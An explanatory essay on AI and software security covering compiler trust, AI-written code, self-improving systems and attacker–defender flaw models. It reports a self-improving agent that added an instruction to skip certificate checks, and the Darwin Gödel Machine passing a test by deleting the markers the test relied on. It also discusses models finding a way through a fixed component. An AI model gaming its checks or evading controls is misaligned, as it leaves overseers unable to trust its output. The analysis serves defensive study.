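David A. Wheeler published a partial answer in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler with a different origin from the suspect one.

1. Compile A's source with B. The result, X, consists of different instructions from A, because B translates differently, but it should do what A's source describes.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, to get Y.
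3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden changes and came from compiling that source with itself, A and X translate in the same way, so Y is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, Y lacks them, so the two differ. The method requires that compiling the same source twice gives identical output. Wheeler later applied it to GCC, a large and widely used compiler.

B can have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain changes aimed at A. If one attacker has altered both compilers, Y can match A and the test passes. The test shows only that A corresponds to its source, so it would miss a secret password that is visible in the source but that nobody noticed.

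If the same AI system wrote both compilers, B is no longer independent. A better choice for B is a compiler archived before the system existed, provided the system has never been able to access the copy or the computer it runs on.

Wheeler's test is much harder to apply to AI models. People can read the code that trains a model but not the weights it produces. If an older model generates some of the training data, it could pass on a hidden tendency that never appears in the code. Researchers could retrain with data from a different model, but the weights would differ even if neither data-generating model had a hidden tendency, so a bit-by-bit comparison could not show whether one had been passed on.

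### When the builder is also an AI system

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing. Daily code contributions per engineer had risen to more than 45 times their 2024 level. If a colleague needed 20 minutes to read an engineer's daily output in 2024, reading it all would now take more than 15 hours. People can therefore read only a small part of the code closely and must leave the rest to automatic tests and AI reviewers. If Claude also writes the tests and reviews the code, a single weakness in Claude could get past both.

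None of this is evidence that the code contains sabotage, and people still direct the work. But Conitzer worries that human approval could become a formality, with people letting a process continue because of the AI system's arguments that it is safe. He points out that a judge may already hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk.

A flaw can also pass from one version to the next without anyone intending it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that can rewrite both its working agent and its own improvement procedure. When the researchers included practice tasks on servers without properly signed certificates, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect against impostor websites. Later versions inherited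 the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean ones. Unlike Thompson's changes, this instruction was readable, so a reviewer could have removed it.

Pu and colleagues also argue that changing the improvement procedure may invalidate earlier verification. Suppose engineers prove that version 1 of a system never reveals a patient's name, and that its improvement procedure rejects any new version that might. Every later version is then safe, by the same kind of two-step proof used for the clinic's guess counter. If version 5 rewrites the procedure, the proof no longer applies to version 6, because the second step relied on the old procedure. Version 6 may still be safe, but engineers need a new proof to show it.

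This is mostly an argument about what could happen. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems whose improvement procedures can be revised focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety limits survive. One earlier case shows how a check can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool results by removing the markers the test used to detect them.

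### Human builders and fixed checks

An AI builder should be compared with real human builders, who can't always be trusted either, rather than with a perfect engineer. In 2024 a developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A contributor had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding it, and part of the attack was in the released files but not in the public source repository. People also make honest mistakes, as both AI companies did with their sandboxes.

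The comparison is fair, but copies of one model are less independent than human colleagues. If two reviewers each miss 1% of bad changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bad change about once in 10,000. Two copies of the same model might miss the same changes, which would bring the rate closer to one in 100. Using models from different developers would help, unless they had learned the same blind spot from similar data.

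A stronger reply is to keep some components outside the self-improvement loop. The AI system may propose changes to everything else, but it can't alter the proof checker, the archived compiler or the offline computer that holds the signing key. Every version then has to pass the same outside check, even if an earlier version has rewritten the improvement procedure. People can still replace these components, but they do it rarely and without the system's tools.

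This works for questions that a small program can decide, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a compiled program matches its source, but not for a question as broad as whether the next version is safe. Keeping a component fixed is also not enough. OpenAI's software service came from an outside supplier, and the models still found a way through it. The component also needs to be simple enough for people to check thoroughly, and the system should have as few ways as possible to interact with it.

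The clinic can apply the same idea to its mail program by asking the supplier to have two organisations with different tools compile each update from the same source and publish fingerprints of the results. The clinic's computers would install an update only if its fingerprint matched both. A flaw in the source would still get through, but an attacker who controlled only one of the two organisations couldn't add anything to the program without the clinic noticing.

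## Judging whether defenders improve as fast as attackers

Most of the audit so far has assumed that only the attacker improves. This understates the defense, because the company that writes the clinic's mail program can use the same AI systems as the attacker. The company also chooses the design, so it can leave out risky features or use a programming language that prevents most memory errors. And it can search for flaws before anyone outside has a copy. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Google, whose AI found a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed. Google repaired it before release.

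### Flaws that only the attacker knows

Suppose the mail program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, the defender finds each one with probability d, and the two searches are independent. The defender repairs everything it finds. On average the attacker finds N × a flaws, and the defender misses a share 1 − d of those, so the number that only the attacker knows is

N × a × (1 − d)

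The table uses 100 flaws and gives both sides the same skill.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 5 | 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Equal progress helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. When each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, the defender repairs only one of the attacker's ten, leaving nine to exploit. When each finds 95, the defender repairs about 90 of the attacker's 95, leaving about five.

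The argument comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They measure the attacker's effort, A, and the defender's effort, D, by the number of flaws each expects to find. The number of flaws known only to the attacker is then min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N. Setting A = aN and D = dN gives the formula above. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half wall.

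The last column of the table is less encouraging, since one flaw may be enough to break in. Both sides would have to find about 99.3% of the flaws to bring the attacker's chance of having at least one that the defender missed down to 50%.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes a similar imbalance in whole networks, where an attacker needs only one working path and the defender has to account for every path. But a path usually has several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. Suppose a network has 50 independent paths of three steps each, and each step succeeds 25% of the time. An attacker who tries them all has a 54% chance of breaking in. Halving the success rate of every step lowers that chance to 9%. Defenders who can't find every flaw can therefore still gain a lot by ensuring that an attacker needs several flaws to break in.

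### How much the two searches overlap

In a dissertation on models of flaw discovery, Ozment found that the convenient assumption of independence did not always hold for the data to which researchers applied it. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to know the particular flaws that defenders find, so repairing them takes little away from attackers. If he is right, more searching by both sides strongly favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study available in 2019 supported Rescorla's claim that attackers and defenders find few of the same flaws, but did not settle it. In their own model, more searching by both sides favours the attacker when both search little, but not when they search a lot.

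Those studies were about human researchers. Two copies of one AI model might find mostly the same flaws, which would help the defender. If c is the correlation between the searches, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they find exactly the same flaws, the attacker's secret flaws become N × a × (1 − a) × (1 − c) for two equally skilled sides. With 100 flaws, of which each side finds half, the attacker alone knows 25 if c is 0, but only 5 if c is 0.8. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, and that this could offset the attacker's early advantage.

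Defenders can also try to increase the overlap. The Register (2015) quotes a researcher who wanted defenders to look for the flaws that attackers already hold, instead of just finding as many as possible. With AI, the supplier of the mail program can do this by running the models attackers are likely to use. It should use several, because a supplier that used only one would miss flaws that an attacker could find with another. Cloudflare warns that a single model tends to look at code in the same way each time, and recommends switching between models.

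### New code and missing repairs

The defender's late advantage also depends on the system having few enough flaws. Suppose a large system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 50. The defender will have missed nearly all of the attacker's 50. If both sides double their effort and find 100 each, the defender will have missed about 99 of the attacker's. More effort by both sides starts to help the defender only when each side finds thousands.

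Some attacks don't rely on a stock of flaws that can run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missiles fired at a ship, where each defensive missile has a fixed chance of missing. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many attacking missiles get through. Fraudulent email probably works in a similar way. If a filter stops 99% of fake messages, the clinic's staff receive 10 when attackers send 1,000, and 10,000 when they send a million.

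AI-written code could keep adding flaws. When each side finds 95% of them, the attacker alone knows about 5 in every 100. If new code raised the total from 100 to more than about 530, the number known only to the attacker would exceed its earlier peak of 25. Companies such as Anthropic produce many times more code per engineer than in 2024, so the number of flaws per line may have to fall a long way just to keep the total steady. Murphy and Stone quote the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to create "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though he also thinks it could help people design products with fewer weaknesses. For example, if a safer programming language removed 70 of the 100 original flaws, the attacker's peak would drop from 25 to 7.5.

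Finding a flaw helps the defender only if the owner installs the repair. If owners install a share i of the repairs, the attacker can use N × a × (1 − d × i) flaws on a typical machine. The table again assumes 100 flaws and equal skill. Its second row uses the share of hosting companies' sites that had fixed PHP two weeks after the October patch, and its fourth row uses the share of self-managed cloud servers that had done so.

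| Share of repairs installed | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| 96% | 9 | 26 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 23% | 10 | 44 | 74 |

If owners install half of the repairs or fewer, equal progress by attackers and defenders never starts to favour the defender. Defenders are worse off than the table suggests, because attackers learn from published repairs about flaws they hadn't found themselves.

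Murphy and Stone think many organisations don't fit arguments about scaling, which assume that defenders respond when attackers invest more. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Such organisations tend to spend more on security only after an attack.

Repairs can also stall before they reach the owner. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that headlines about AI's ability to find flaws rarely consider the costs and incentives of fixing them. They focus instead on how many repairs defenders can complete. Maintainers had marked only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as fixed. Until a repair exists, i is zero.

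Ciphers fit the model badly because only a few are in wide use, so one discovery can affect everybody, and the repair is a migration that takes years. No repair can protect a message that an eavesdropper has already recorded, so further progress can only help the attacker on that message. The defender's best case is a new cipher that nobody uses yet. An AI model found HAWK's weakness before release, so the designers lost only their work.

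### Who gets the best model first

In the tables so far, both sides are equally skilled. If the defender instead finds 95% of 100 flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker knows, on average, 2.5 flaws that the defender missed. If their skills are reversed, that number rises to 47.5.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before the public had a comparable model. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. This gave the defenders a head start of about two months, which was longer than the 38 days Synack's customers took on average to repair a flaw in 2025, but shorter than the 71 days PHP's maintainers took.

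If the public model finds mostly the same flaws as the restricted one, a head start is worth more than it would be if the two found flaws independently, because defenders have already repaired the flaws attackers are about to find. But the head start favours the organisations on the list. The clinic gains only if its suppliers are among them and it installs their updates.

With self-improving AI, a lead of a few months could matter much more. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each side can find 10 of them today. The table applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula to the situation 24 months later. The attacker is either steady (four doublings) or accelerating (seven), as in the audit, and the defender has the same two options.

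| Attacker's progress | Defender's progress | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 134 |
| Accelerating | Steady | 840 |
| Steady | Accelerating | 0 |
| Accelerating | Accelerating | 0 |

The zeros are too optimistic because, in the formula, the last flaw is no harder to find than the first. The second row is the most worrying. A defender who follows the accelerating curve but gets each model six months late would complete only four doublings, the same as a steady defender. By month 24, a six-month delay sets a defender back three doublings on the accelerating curve, compared with one on the steady curve.

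The companies with the strongest models are not currently trying to steal from anyone. The lattice results came from Claude models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thinks some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

That lead may be short. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* estimates that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most. Some of these public models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. The essay also predicts that hostile states will match the frontier within months.

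Theft could end a lead sooner. CBS News points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking, so somebody might steal a codebreaking method that they discover. A method is also easier to steal than a model, because a new attack on a cipher might fit in an email, while the weights of a large model fill many disks.

A lead can also lose its value when performance in a field reaches a ceiling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a better model then offers defenders little or no advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence. Finding flaws favours defence at the ceiling, provided owners install the repairs, because a defender who knows every flaw can remove them all. Breaking a cipher doesn't favour defence, because once an attacker has a practical method, the defender gains nothing from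 having a faster one.

### Private disclosure and its critics

Anyone who discovers a weakness has to decide whom to tell first. Anthropic held back its lattice results for two weeks in November 2026 while outside cryptographers and the US government read drafts.

On November 25, Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding startling cryptographic results. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that, over the following weekend, Elon Musk said he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

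On November 29, an Anthropic engineer linked to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that the group exists to advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break, but many people took its launch as evidence of one. The engineer then had to explain that he wasn't announcing anything.

The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. Anybody who can guess a title can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing. Hoskinson had not added a secret random string to the title before hashing it, which would have prevented this. Mowshowitz recounts that somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning. Anthropic published about 11 hours later.

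The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the secrecy shameful, saying that the result was harmless and that weeks of silence had caused needless panic. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had received a draft and publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners before publication. The Block reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had also alarmed company boards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

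Knodel blames the commentators instead. She thinks everybody should have waited for the disclosure and that the review group acted as it should have. Its members had a difficult job, because they had to judge whether the attack threatened systems in use before they could honestly rule that out. One member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, since nothing else would make him trust it more.

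Publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders in some cases and attackers in others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison of software with minefields. Publishing software code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret and outsiders can help fix them. An army that published a map of its mines would learn little from outsiders and would help the enemy.

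The lattice attack resembles the software. Nobody can carry it out, and other researchers can use it to improve the standards, so Glazer has a good case for earlier publication. Once reviewers had confirmed that no system in use was at risk, Anthropic could easily have said so in a short statement, but that might not have stopped the rumours. According to The Tech Portal, Aaronson had already written that the coming result would not endanger deployed systems, and people went on speculating.

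The discoveries behind the NSA's December 2 notice are more like the minefield, because they affect cryptography in use that owners need months or years to replace. If Anthropic already knew of them in late November, it also couldn't have promised that all deployed cryptography was safe.

The agencies tried to urge speed without causing panic. The NSA called the threat significant, but said in a joint statement with two other US agencies that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, Kobeissi accepted that the notice strengthened the case for moving faster, but said that it did not justify panic and that nothing in it showed 256-bit curves to be broken. He was therefore criticizing Anthropic's communication without denying that AI threatens cryptography.

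Keeping the techniques secret seems to have given some defenders time. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the researchers had been responsible and there was time before anybody released the techniques (The Journal, *Do not ignore this*, 2026). Cloudflare had received a briefing and moved its target for a full post-quantum transition from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Ignore This* (2026). The clinic received no briefing and has only the general advice to upgrade.

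The attacks may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI have each found weaknesses, so a third developer may well do the same. If other developers are only a few months behind, somebody could rediscover the attacks before Cloudflare finishes in 2027, and long before the US government's 2030 deadline for its most important systems. Private disclosure is still the better choice, but it only helps owners who use the time to replace what is vulnerable.

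Chris Peikert, another member of the review group, wants more defenders. In a November 20 article, he asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time. In the flaw model, this would raise d without raising a.

### Who expects which side to win

Daniele Micciancio, who helped set up the review group, is one of the optimists among cryptographers. He told Metz that people have always tested cryptography by attacking it, and that AI makes this easier. He expects AI to eventually help people design better cryptography and understand the mathematics underneath it. The history of HAWK supports him, but better cryptography in the long run won't protect messages sent in the meantime.

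Vitalik Buterin responded to the lattice papers mainly by calling for backups. He described the attack as "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. He was especially concerned about methods for computing on encrypted data, because the efficient ones use structured lattices. As a backup, he proposes obfuscation, which lets people run a program without being able to see how it works. His version would hide the program's logic inside an object of about one gigabyte. This is practical only if computers keep getting cheaper, but it would give defenders an alternative if structured lattices failed. Micciancio and Buterin could both be right, since stronger designs may arrive only after some of the present ones have broken.

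Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. For the clinic, resilience would include offline backups and the ability to keep treating patients during an outage.

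The argument about slow organisations in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology implies a disadvantage for defenders. A hospital has to test, approve and pay for a new defence, but the newsletter concedes that an attacker can cause harm without going through any such process. Its reply to the journalist Derek Thompson still opposes strict limits on AI releases, partly because they would gain only a few months. Thompson thinks the dangers justify extraordinary government action. But the two sides are closer on head starts, because the reply accepts that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time.

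People who expect attackers to gain a decisive lead usually base this on how each side searches for flaws. Cloud Security Alliance argues that attackers have a bounded search, while defenders must check paths that multiply with every new connection. It says AI amplifies this imbalance, although AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws faster. The flaw model supports a lasting lead if attackers have much better AI models, if owners don't install repairs, or if new flaws arrive faster than defenders can find them. It doesn't support one for a well-run system whose owner has equal access to AI models.

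The available evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI overall. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that defensive AI can shift the balance unpredictably, since a tool that detects flaws also helps attackers find them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that an overall answer would be of little use, because defenders should try to shift the balance in their favour either way.

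Murphy and Stone expect leading organisations, the best-equipped companies, to keep up with attackers, but they expect attackers to reach many more of the trailing ones. This distinction is more useful to the clinic than a single verdict on all defenders. The clinic can't hire Google's security team, but it can move its email to a provider that installs patches itself, as the hosting companies did for PHP.
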